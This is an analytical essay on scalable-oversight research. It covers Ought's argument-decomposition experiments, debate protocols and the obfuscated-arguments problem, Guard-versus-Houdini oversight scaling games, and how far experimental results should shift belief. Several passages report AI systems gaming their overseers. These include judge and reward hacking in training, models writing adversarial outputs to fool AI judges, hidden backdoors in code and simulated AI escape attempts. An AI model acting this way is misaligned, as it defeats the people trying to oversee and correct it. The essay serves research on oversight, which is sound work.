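In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) tested whether people could recognise a false claim without ever seeing the whole argument for it. Staff read Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote claims about them, roughly half true and half false. They supported each claim with smaller claims, and each smaller claim with short quotations. Another person who had read the review added quotations to undermine the argument. Each judge then saw one step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the evidence shown. If the judges thought any step was probably invalid, Ought rejected the whole claim.

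People who saw only the main claim were guessing. Judges did better with the arguments, and they strongly doubted at least one step for nine of the false claims but only one of the true claims. With settings chosen to avoid accepting false claims, the method accepted 11 of 49 claims, 10 of which were true, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true claims.

The difficulty is that judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the result depended on how the researchers combined their estimates. They had to decide whether to rely on the most doubtful judge or a more typical one, and how likely a step had to seem to count as valid:

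| Estimate used for each step | Likelihood required | Share of accepted claims that were true | Share of true claims accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the lowest | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| A quarter of the way up | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The middle one | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51. Ought's best settings look much less impressive because Ought chose its settings after seeing the data. Even judges who were guessing scored 0.55 when the researchers chose their settings the same way.

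Splitting an argument further also did not clearly help. Two-level arguments reached an accuracy of 0.69, against 0.65 for one-level arguments, a difference of about two claims. For decomposition to take a supervisor far beyond what she can judge directly, deeper trees must work better than shallow ones, at least up to a point. Ought hoped to show this improvement with five-level trees but never published such a test.

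The mistakes are better evidence than the scores on whether hard questions can be split into checkable parts. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", which could describe teenagers. Anyone who read the whole review would have realised that the characters were adults, but the clues were scattered and no 200-character quotation could correct the impression. In another review, no single sentence made it clear that the critic liked the film. Only a whole paragraph did, and it was too long to give to a judge.

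The judges also tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50 per cent for most steps, including steps towards false claims. Ought studied nine false claims that its method had accepted under one setting and found that, in eight cases, judges had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. Adding more votes would not correct this mistake if most judges made it.

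The design was partly to blame for this, because the person arguing against a claim could only quote the review and couldn't write that the evidence didn't support the conclusion. Ought proposed allowing explanations, simplifying each step and building larger trees, but had tried none of these when it published. But the design also favoured the method in one respect, since the same staff wrote the claims and the arguments and chose claims that suited two-level trees.

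### Why Ought stopped

These were the last human experiments on decomposition that Ought reported. In October 2020, Ought announced that it had wrapped up this work at the end of 2019, but gave no reason. It had since built Elicit, then a forecasting tool.

The accompanying post, Ought's *Judgmental forecasting today* (2020), argues that good reasoning will become abundant only if machines do most of it, because "human work is too expensive". This explains why the product needed language models, but it doesn't directly explain why the experiments ended. The post still lists decomposition and debate, which it calls unproven, among the approaches that might be needed to exceed human ability.

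Ought gave a fuller explanation in a forum Q&A in August 2022. It said choosing the right task for its experiments had been about as hard as choosing the right method. It could have asked people to reason about essays, exam questions, film reviews or forecasts, and had no good grounds for preferring one. When an experiment failed, the team couldn't tell whether it had failed because of the method or whether a simpler task would have been a better test. The findings also seemed unlikely to hold for whatever task an AI would eventually do. With a product, users determined which tasks mattered. The team also said it liked building things and got quicker feedback that way.

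The team gave this account more than two years later, while explaining why its product was a good idea, so it may make the decision look tidier than it was. But it matches what Ought had written at the time about unsuitable tasks, unskilled players and trees that never finished. Ought did not say that decomposition had failed. By 2022 Elicit had become a research assistant that split questions about scientific papers into parts for language models. In September of that year, Ought released a tutorial and a software library for writing programs of this kind.

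### Null, inconclusive and discontinued

A research programme can end because of money, staff or a better idea, and outsiders then learn only what its managers thought was worth doing next. Discussions of Ought nonetheless often treat the end of its programme as a negative result. An experiment gives a null result if it would probably have detected an effect of the expected size but did not. It is inconclusive if it would probably have looked much the same whether or not the effect existed.

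None of Ought's experiments produced a null result in this sense. The reading sessions and the relay were inconclusive, mainly because participants had too little time. The music-review games were still inconclusive when Ought changed its approach. The film-review experiments gave a weak positive result for checking single steps and an inconclusive one for whether more levels help. Ought discontinued the whole programme. Wentworth's argument that organisations divide up thinking badly might explain why the work was so hard, but these experiments neither confirm nor refute it.

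Supporters of decomposition had not expected easy success. Before anyone had played the relay, Rohin Shah predicted that one hard problem would take more than 50 times as long by relay as it would take him alone, and might never be solved. He thought problems that take one person 45 minutes were much more promising. He stayed hopeful about decomposition afterwards, which was consistent with his having expected the relay to go badly.

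A participant in another forum discussion attributed this to the kind of test Ought preferred. Ought looked for experiments that would support a case for safety if they succeeded, such as getting people who had never read a textbook to solve its hardest exercise in short pieces, rather than experiments whose failure would show that decomposition cannot work. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that decomposition works. She gives a very ambitious experiment a 10 per cent chance of success if decomposition works and 2 per cent if it doesn't. A success would raise her confidence in decomposition to 83 per cent, but a failure would lower it only to 48 per cent.

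Ought's failures are weak evidence against decomposition, but its defenders can't point to any test that it could have failed but passed. In a better test, researchers would predict beforehand how much deeper trees should help, then compare them with one person who has the same total time. Ought's report recommended settling more of the design in advance, and Ought's chief operating officer, who posts as jungofthewon, later asked what preregistration would look like for alignment research.

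### A flaw that nobody can find

The most influential finding about decomposition came from a separate set of human experiments, which Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020). People debated before human judges under rules based on the original proposal. Barnes and Christiano countered several tricks that dishonest debaters used, but they had no solution to one, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They thought this problem might seriously limit both debate and iterated amplification.

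An example from arithmetic shows how someone can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where. A computer can quickly establish that a 600-digit number is not prime, but finding its factors may take far longer than any debate could last. Suppose Alice says that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob has tested the number and knows that Alice is wrong, but the judge doesn't understand his test. Bob therefore has to say which of the thousand claims is false, and he doesn't know. If he picks one at random, he will almost certainly pick a true one and lose.

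Questioning Alice won't help, because she doesn't know where the factor is either. The judge also can't let Bob win just for saying that there must be an error somewhere. If she did, Bob could make the same claim against a sound argument about a number that really is prime, and the judge couldn't tell the two cases apart.

The theorem that Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 avoided this by giving both debaters unlimited computing power, so that Bob could always find the false claim. Barnes and Christiano's debaters were people, who cannot always find it. Theorists then began to design protocols for debaters with limited computing power. A 2024 protocol solved the problem for some questions, but *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) says that using it on a tree of claims takes about as much computing as working through the entire tree. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated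 Arguments* explains that this is a serious limitation because an AI may reach an answer by a short route that only another AI could judge, while the version a person could check is far too long for anyone to write out.

Decomposition without debate has the same weakness. If a thousand helpers each report that their range contains no factor and one of them is mistaken, the person overseeing them sees a thousand similar answers and can't tell from those which one is wrong. Leike and others expect such arguments to matter little for alignment research for some time, but this forecast about which arguments models will use does not remove the problem.

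### Estimating instead of finding

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) describes a form of debate meant to spare the honest player from having to search for the false claim. The estimator only has to say how likely each of the prover's smaller claims is to be true. To win, the prover has to show that some estimate is too high or too low.

In the example, Bob would give each of Alice's thousand claims a 99.9 per cent probability of being true, which is consistent with his being certain that one of them is false. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she cannot show that any estimate is wrong, and her false argument no longer wins.

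But suppose the number is prime and Alice is honest. Bob can give the same thousand estimates and again say there is probably a factor somewhere. To defeat him, Alice would have to prove for each estimate that the right figure is 100 per cent rather than 99.9, and the protocol can't reliably detect such small differences. The protocol therefore needs a stability assumption, which is roughly that the conclusion must not depend on tiny changes in the estimated probabilities.

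*Prover-Estimator Debate* presents this assumption as necessary for usefulness but not for safety, because the protocol discourages dishonesty even when the assumption fails. Buhl and colleagues note that the protocol gives no answer when an argument isn't stable, and that it would not be very useful if this happened often. A developer who can't get an answer on an important question may also be tempted to use a less safe method.

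Beth Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for decomposition. A reply suggested that most people who knew of the problem should change their minds, because they had feared that liars would win, and under the new protocol the only danger is that honest players fail to win. Both points are reasonable, since the protocol makes the failure much less dangerous but still doesn't help with questions whose true answers it cannot confirm. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, lists prover–estimator debate among protocols that are all insufficient in some way.

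### What the stability condition excludes

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of questions. One of their examples is a claim that counts as true if most of the relevant published papers support it. Alice says that two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support don't support it. Bob can therefore choose one of those papers at random and have at least a one-in-four chance of exposing her, without knowing in advance which papers are the problem.

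If Alice says instead that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single mistake would overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the protocol, he can object that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses.

To measure sensitivity, Bob gives each smaller claim a weight so that any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight across all claims that meets this condition, and Bob picks claims with probability proportional to their weight. If 66 of the 99 papers support the claim, 17 errors would overturn the majority, so a weight of 1/17 for each supporting paper is enough and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If 50 papers support it, a single error would overturn the majority, so each supporting paper needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50.

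The two players then repeat the process on the claim that Bob has picked, until they reach one that a person can judge directly. With d levels,

chance of catching a false answer ≥ 1 / ρᵈ

With three levels and ρ at 4, each run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer, so about 190 runs would catch it with 95 per cent probability. Checking every claim at the bottom of a three-level tree with 99 branches at each point would take 970,299 human judgments.

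The new protocol has stronger guarantees than prover–estimator debate. Its guarantees hold for each question rather than on average, and the honest strategy is best for each player whatever the other does. In prover–estimator debate, the estimator's winning strategy could depend on the prover's in complicated ways. Li and colleagues expect training to be easier under the new protocol, but their paper contains no experiments.

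The newer protocol can't be used to answer any questions that the older one couldn't. Li and colleagues prove that, for a given tree, any protocol that relies only on human judgments needs at least about ρᵈ of them. The condition excludes arguments in which every step has to be right, because one error anywhere overturns the conclusion and ρ equals the number of steps, which is 1,000 for Alice's thousand ranges. Ought's rule for film reviews, which rejected a claim if a single step failed, has the same form and was manageable only because the arguments had about four steps.

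Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, since people should distrust an argument that rests on many fuzzy judgments and fails if one of them is wrong. That advice works well in social science, where evidence tends to accumulate, but less well for a claim that a million lines of code contain no security hole, which is false if any one part has a hole. The opposite claim is easy to check, because whoever makes it only has to point to the hole. So the protocol suits an overseer who wants to confirm a fault an AI has found much better than one who wants to be told that there are none. Alice may sometimes find a less sensitive argument for the same conclusion, such as several independent lines of evidence, but nothing guarantees that one exists.

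Two more assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to real supervision. The first is that an honest Alice can answer every smaller question correctly, so the protocol doesn't help with conclusions that a model reaches by something like intuition and can't break down. The second is that human judgment is a fixed source of right answers to the simplest questions, but Ought's judges disagreed widely about single steps and shared a tendency to believe false ones.

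### When language models do the parts

Language models remove the practical obstacle that Ought faced, since they can work through a large tree without tiring or needing hourly pay. Most tests of this kind have measured whether splitting a task makes a model more capable. EleutherAI gave GPT-3 arithmetic expressions with nested brackets. The model solved 66 per cent of the simplest ones when it wrote out each step, and 15 per cent when it had to answer at once. With three levels of brackets, the figures were 17 per cent and under 2 per cent. On harder word problems, where the model first had to work out which calculations to do, writing out steps made almost no difference and results stayed close to chance.

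Those experiments show that a model can do more in small steps, at least when someone has already supplied the procedure. They don't test supervision, because nobody was trying to pass off a wrong answer and no limited judge had to detect one. The evidence for Elicit has the same gap. In 2022, Ought said about 10,000 people used it each month and that users reported saving an hour or two a week, which is evidence that the product was useful. Ought also argued that such a system is easier to supervise because people can inspect the small steps. That may well be right, but these figures don't test it.

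More recent work comes closer to supervision but doesn't quite reach it. Li and colleagues point to a large training project from 2025 in which one model criticised mathematical proofs and another criticised the criticisms. This trains models to check work, but the purpose was to produce better mathematics, and the checkers were strong models rather than limited supervisors. Guan and Hou tried to train models with prover–estimator debate, which had the right structure, but the models were too weak for the failure to be much evidence about decomposition.

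A proper test could reuse Ought's 2019 design, which has one honest expert, one deceptive expert and a judge who sees 650 characters. Models could do the 195 assignments that occupied 22 people for two months, and researchers could run enough trees to compare those with two levels to those with five. That would address the expense and the unfinished trees, but researchers would still have to choose a task whose results carry over to the work people want AI to do, which Ought also found difficult. If models also replaced the judge, people would still need to judge a sample of the steps, because the problem found in the experiment with film reviews was in how people judge.

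## Which results should change minds, and by how much

Ought's failures moved few people, partly because even supporters of decomposition had expected the early attempts to go badly. In general, a result should move someone only as far as the rival views gave it different chances beforehand:

new odds = old odds × P(result if the agenda is sound) / P(result if it is not)

In a hypothetical experiment, debate fails to help the judge. Suppose a reader gives this null result a probability of 0.6 if the agenda is sound, since today's judges and debaters are crude, and 0.8 if it is not. The ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is 3 to 4. If she began with even odds that the agenda is sound, her odds are now 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 per cent. A success would have had probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, so it would have doubled her odds and raised the probability to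 about 67 per cent. With these numbers, a success should change her mind more than a failure.

A null result like this does little to narrow the disagreement between defenders and sceptics. A defender who starts out 90 per cent confident ends at 87 per cent, and a sceptic who starts at 10 per cent ends at about 8.

The numbers also depend on what "sound" means. A null result with a badly trained judge is quite likely even if oversight will one day work for AI around human level, so it barely counts against that claim. It counts more against the claim that debate already improves the training of current models, because a null result would be much less likely if that were true. From here on, "sound" means that the methods can be enough to oversee AI at or somewhat above human level.

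On some views, almost every experimental result is equally likely, so experiments can hardly change the minds of people who hold those views. Examples are Collman's fear of a method that passes its tests and then fails, and the argument that every null result is due to the models used at the time.

### Repeats, small samples and missing failures

Suppose five experiments all produce the null result from the example. Multiplying their likelihood ratios gives 0.75⁵, or about 0.24, which would lower someone's confidence from 50 per cent to 19 per cent. This calculation is correct only if the experiments have separate reasons to fail.

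Suppose instead that all five use the same judge model, and that there is a 50 per cent chance that this model can't follow a debate. If it can't, every experiment gives a null whatever the truth about the agenda. If it can, a null has a probability of 0.2 if the agenda is sound and 0.6 if it is not. For one experiment, this gives the same figures as before:

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

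For five nulls in a row, the figures are

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.500 and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.539

The ratio is now 0.93, which leaves her confidence at 48 per cent. Five null results have changed her view less than one did, because five in a row make it about 96 per cent likely that the judge model is the problem. If the judge's flaw were milder, repeating the experiment would still add some evidence, but a null result with a different judge and different questions would add more.

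The two null results from Parrish and colleagues used the same dataset and many of the same arguments, so sceptics should count them as little more than one result. The gains that Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, and Arnesen and colleagues reported when the story was hidden from the judge also came from that dataset, so defenders shouldn't treat them as fully independent evidence either.

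A null result is also weak evidence against an effect if the experiment would probably have missed it. Statistical power is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size when it exists. With the usual 5 per cent rate of false alarms, the likelihood ratio of a null result, comparing an effect of that size with no effect, is (1 − power) / 0.95. Someone who starts out 50 per cent confident that the effect exists should drop to 46 per cent after a null result at 20 per cent power, and to about 10 per cent after one at 90 per cent power.

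One study can have high power for one question and low power for another. Recchia and colleagues recruited 192 people, which gave them an 85 per cent chance of detecting a small advantage for people with a model's help over the model alone. Those people scored 71 per cent and the model alone scored 75 (p = 0.007), which is stronger evidence against an advantage than a null result would be. The same study found no significant benefit from reading arguments for both answers. If every answer counts as independent, the study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of four points but an 86 per cent chance of detecting a gain of ten, so this result is evidence against a large benefit but not against a small one.

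Unpublished failures also affect how much a published result should change minds. Suppose researchers publish every success but only a quarter of their null results. With the first example's probabilities, 73 per cent of published results would be successes if the agenda is sound, and 50 per cent if it is not. A published success would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.45 instead of 2, and a published null about 0.55 instead of 0.75. Readers should therefore give published successes less weight and published nulls more.

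Nobody knows the true share. The bias is probably milder than in the example, because many null results on oversight have been published, including those for most of EleutherAI's attempted improvements, and Kenton and colleagues described the preliminary runs in which their critic took over. But outsiders can't tell how many of Google DeepMind's unpublished debate experiments failed.

### What happens as the capability gap grows

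Sceptics and defenders both care less about today's averages than about where they are heading as AI pulls ahead of its overseers. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure that trend. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. They had models play both roles against one another and gave each model a separate score for each role. The scores work like Elo ratings in chess, where only the difference between two players matters:

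chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's score − Guard's score) / 400))

The Guard wins half the time when the scores are equal and 9 per cent of the time when the Houdini leads by 400 points.

The next step is to relate skill at a game to general ability, g, which Engels and colleagues took from Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes between chatbot replies. They expected a relationship in three pieces:

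- If g is below g₁, the model can't play properly, and its game score stays at a low level, E₁.
- If g is between g₁ and g₂, its game score is E₁ + α(g − g₁), a straight line with slope α.
- If g is above g₂, it plays as well as the game allows, and its score stays at a high level, E₂.

A simple counting game showed all three pieces. For the oversight games, the researchers used a statistical criterion to decide how many pieces the data justified. The two slopes matter most because they determine whether overseers gain on their opponents or fall behind as models improve. Overseers gain where the Guard's line is steeper than the Houdini's.

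| Game | What the Guard has to do | As general ability rises | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds | Judges improve, debaters get no better at misleading them | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the killer hidden among the players | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
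| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Guards improve, Houdinis barely do | 9.4% |

The success rates are calculated with bootstrapping through models of intermediate ability taken into account. More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. Suppose a Guard beats an equally capable Houdini 91 per cent of the time, and both game scores rise point for point with general ability. Against a Houdini 400 points more capable, a single step succeeds half the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76 per cent of the time each, or 58 per cent together, and three equal steps succeed 56 per cent of the time together. If the Guard has no advantage over an equally capable Houdini, a single step is the best way to cover the same 400 points, and it succeeds only 9 per cent of the time.

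Debate's first place in the table is misleading. As Engels and colleagues point out, a judge who tosses a coin wins half the debates, whereas a player who guesses almost never wins the other games. Debate's success rate of 51.7 per cent is therefore close to what we would expect with no oversight.

The slopes for debate are more encouraging. The sceptics' argument depends on judges needing to be more competent as debaters become more able. In this game judges didn't need to be, because the outcome depended on the judge's ability and hardly at all on the debaters'. On the fitted lines, the poor result at a wide gap comes from a weak judge, not strong debaters. But the data are thin, with only 20 questions from each of four datasets, and on one dataset neither role improved.

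The larger problem is that nobody observed a gap of 400 points. The tested models ranged from 1103 to 1377 on the general scale, a span of 274. The estimates extend straight lines beyond the data and assume that the lines never flatten, although the three-piece model predicts that they eventually will. In a blog post with the same title as their paper, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, the researchers write that success falls to about zero at a gap of around 1,000 points. That claim can't apply to debate if, as they write in the paper, debate levels off near 50 per cent.

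The games also only loosely resemble real oversight. In the code game, stronger models wrote more working backdoors, but those backdoors were no more likely to get past the Guard. The Houdini's steep line in that game therefore reflects programming skill more than skill at hiding backdoors. In the wargames, another model narrated the story and decided whether the AI had escaped. It included a scientist called Dr Anya Sharma, apparently a character from a chatbot site, in 12 per cent of the games. The researchers told the models to misbehave and assumed that the two debaters in the debate game would not collude.

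Sceptics and defenders both expected oversight to succeed less often as the capability gap widens, so that result should change neither side's mind. The difference between the games is more informative because it suggests that the trend depends on the protocol. Researchers could now test the extrapolation by fitting the trend lines to older models and predicting how well a 2024 judge would do against 2026 debaters.

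During training, a model may fool its judge because it is stronger than the judge or because the judge is poor. Kenton and colleagues wrote in 2026 that reward hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the model. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested this by training two small models on school mathematics against a range of judges. In one of two comparisons chosen in advance, the model got past the judge with the bigger lead 3.5 times sooner than the other judge was passed. If relative strength were what mattered, that judge should have held out at least as long as the other. Across all 12 pairings, the final depth of judge hacking had a rank correlation of −0.69 with how well the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones at the start, and only −0.30 with the judge's lead over the model.

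If the judge's own ability sets the limit, more capable AI would not automatically make people easier to fool. But 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they judged, and the exception came from a different model family and solved the problems about as well as the model it judged. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the case that matters, where the judge is weaker than the model it judges. Its clearest result is that three judges of nearly the same size, from different families, ended up with judge-hacking scores between 0.37 and 0.85 on a scale that runs to 1. A training result from one judge family could look quite different with another.

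### Mistakes that judge and model share

Elo scores compare how good two models are but don't measure which mistakes they make. A judge that is wrong about the same things as the model it supervises will approve those mistakes, however accurate it is elsewhere.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more often models make the same mistakes than would be expected by chance, given their accuracy. More capable models shared more mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one large Qwen model accepted 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was right more often (51 per cent against 41 on a multiple-choice version). *Correlated Errors in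 Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put figures on this for current judges. Three frontier models from different companies were each right at least 91 per cent of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. To see what that does to a panel, they use

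effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. Three judges at 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine was worth about 2.2, and all nine were wrong on 5.1 per cent of items, when independent judges would almost never have been.

In Hossain and colleagues' study, the pairs that shared the fewest errors combined a frontier model with a much weaker open model, at a correlation of 0.07. A wide capability gap may therefore reduce shared errors. Suppose a model gets 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong. A judge with the same error rate would repeat 10 per cent of the model's mistakes if their errors were independent. At a correlation of 0.56, it would repeat 60 per cent. A much weaker judge that is wrong 35 per cent of the time would repeat only 45 per cent at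 a correlation of 0.07. The weak judge would catch more of the model's mistakes, but it would also reject about a third of the right answers, compared with 4 per cent for the strong judge.

This complicates the trend that sceptics expect. Shared errors should be worst when the two models are close in ability, which is also when a measure based on skill looks most reassuring. The models would be this close if developers use each generation to supervise the next. When the gap in ability is wide, the judge's own mistakes become the bigger problem.

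Choosing a judge from another company may not help much. Hossain and colleagues predicted in advance that models from the same family would share more errors than models from different families. This held on one dataset but not on their main one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. Some of this overlap may come from disputed answer keys, since a judge that disagrees with a wrong key is counted as mistaken. Adding weaker models to a panel does bring in independent evidence. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, it raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but a vote among the three frontier models alone was still slightly more accurate.

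Most of these studies compared judges on fixed questions, so they don't show what happens when a model trains against a judge that shares its blind spots. Goel and colleagues came closest to testing this. Across 12 pairs of models, they found that students in weak-to-strong training gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors. People may share fewer errors with an AI than another AI would, but *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that even trained judges show anchoring (relying too heavily on the first figure they hear), hindsight bias and errors in statistical reasoning.

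Shared errors are a moderate reason for pessimism about AI judges that closely resemble the models they supervise. They are much weaker evidence about human judges.

### What people said beforehand

If the rule is to compare predictions, the best evidence about who understands the problem would be a list of forecasts with dates. The list is short, and few of its entries are precise:

| Date | Who | Statement | What has happened since |
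|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Irving and colleagues | In debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie | Fits results with hidden texts, unclear elsewhere |
| July 2023 | OpenAI's Superalignment team | Find out within four years how to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher | The four years end in July 2027 |
| July 2023 | Leike | Obfuscated arguments won't be a big obstacle for a while in alignment research | No direct test |
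| 2024 | Kenton and colleagues | Weak results are no reason to give up, since nobody had trained the debaters | Training improved answers in 2026, but judges did not become more accurate |
| 2024 | Mowshowitz | It is extremely hard to get a judge to do better than trusting the stronger model | People failed to in 2025; some judge models managed it in 2026 |
| 2024 | Collman | Research will produce a method that seems to work before one that does | Fits the 2026 successes, and would fit almost any success |

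Kenton and colleagues deserve credit for naming the missing part, because later results that included it were better, but only some credit, because they gave no figure and the benefit came mainly from slowing judge hacking. Mowshowitz was right about people but too pessimistic about models, at least when the stronger model isn't trying to deceive.

The sceptics' main arguments contain no forecast of what debate training would show. In 2022, after Ought had stopped its human experiments, Wentworth explained why they had disappointed, so his account didn't predict the results. Neither side made a dated forecast that AI agents would recover nearly all of the performance gap on small models. Wen and colleagues mention that several directions they had expected to fail succeeded, but they reported those expectations only after the results were in.

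Recchia and colleagues left the clearest record of what researchers expected, because they registered eight predictions before their study. Four held up. People became more accurate after talking to the model, moved towards its answers, and moved less when it was wrong. The four predictions that mattered for oversight failed. People with the model's help did not outperform the model, and none of the three predicted benefits of reading both sides' arguments appeared. Researchers trying to make oversight work had expected more from it than they got, which is a modest reason to lower other hopeful forecasts about simple methods.

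### Results that would move people

Buhl and colleagues rest their safety case on four claims: that the AI has become good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it stays honest once deployed, and that its job tolerates some errors. Nearly every experiment so far bears on the first two. Another finding that debate helps judges answer questions about stories they can't read, or that it doesn't help an untrained judge, would too. But both supporters and skeptics of debate already expect such results, so neither group should change its mind.

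A more useful test would compare debate with open consultancy, using human judges and questions that a frontier model gets wrong. Carro and colleagues' participants improved with debate, but the comparison was with assigned consultancy. Recchia and colleagues' study provides a starting point, with 192 questions on which the model's initial answer was wrong. People got 72 of these right, but only 40 of those 72 came from catching the model in contradictions or working out the answer from what it told them. If debate raised success on such questions from 40 to 50 per cent, detecting the difference with 80 per cent power would take about 390 judgments of wrong answers per group. The judges must also see questions that the model gets right, or they could succeed by always disagreeing with it. If the model is wrong on a quarter of the questions, the whole experiment needs about 3,000 judgments,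 four times as many as Recchia and colleagues' study.

Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. If a model is wrong on 5 per cent of questions and the key is wrong on another 2 per cent, more than a quarter of the model's apparent mistakes are mistakes in the key. Experts would have to recheck every apparent mistake to find them.

For debate training, the most surprising success would be training that stays stable without word limits on tasks that have no checkable answers, which even Kenton and colleagues don't expect yet. Weak-to-strong training needs a method that works on a production model without adjustment, since the one attempt on Claude Sonnet 4 produced no measurable gain. Anthropic reported a related success in August 2026. Its agents had found fixes for alignment failures on small models, and those fixes still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, though the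 agents had tests for each failure to guide them.

Judge hacking would count against the agenda if it returned after each of a set number of repairs, such as ten. The important measurement is how long each repair lasts. If each one lasts longer than the one before, developers are making progress even though the hacking always comes back. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) is a warning that a better judge can change the hacking without ending it. Researchers switched to judges that reason before they decide, and the trained models then scored well even with the AI judge that served as the gold standard. They did so by learning to write adversarial outputs, which also did well on a popular benchmark.

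A null result would count most against debate when the critic is clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes this as half of the condition for debate to help. The researchers should also confirm beforehand that the judge checks the critic's claims, so that a null result can't be explained by the judge's failure to check them.

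None of these tests involves an AI that deceives for its own reasons, so they should change Collman's mind less than other sceptics' minds. The table gives invented probabilities for each result, first if the agenda is sound and then if it is not, and shows the resulting confidence that it is sound for someone who starts at 50 per cent. Readers who disagree can substitute their own probabilities.

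| Result | Who should move | Why | Invented chances | From 50% to | Could researchers run it now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With debate, human judges beat open consultancy on questions a frontier model gets wrong, with little loss on the rest | Sceptics who think judges can only defer | Deferring to the model fails on exactly these questions | 0.5 and 0.2 | 71% | Yes, with about 3,000 judgments and expert-checked answers |
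| Debate training stays stable without word limits on tasks lacking checkable answers | Sceptics, and defenders who expect hacking by default | Removes the two main conditions on the 2026 success | 0.3 and 0.05 | 86% | Yes, at companies that train large models, if people check a sample |
| A weak-to-strong method transfers unchanged to a production model | People who think high PGRs are peculiar to small models | Developers could choose a method before they have an answer key | 0.3 and 0.15 | 67% | Yes, inside an AI company |
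| Judge hacking returns after each of ten repairs, no more slowly each time | Defenders of debate training | Suggests that the supply of exploits isn't running out | 0.2 and 0.6 | 25% | Yes, first on small models |
| A well-powered null where the critic clearly outperforms the judge and the judge checks its claims | Defenders who rely on the proposed condition | Debate fails where it should work best | 0.2 and 0.5 | 29% | Yes, and cheaply |
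| A fixed judge gets steadily worse as the debaters get stronger | Defenders who think people are already competent enough | The competence a judge needs would be rising with AI ability | 0.1 and 0.5 | 17% | Yes, with an old judge model and a series of newer debaters |
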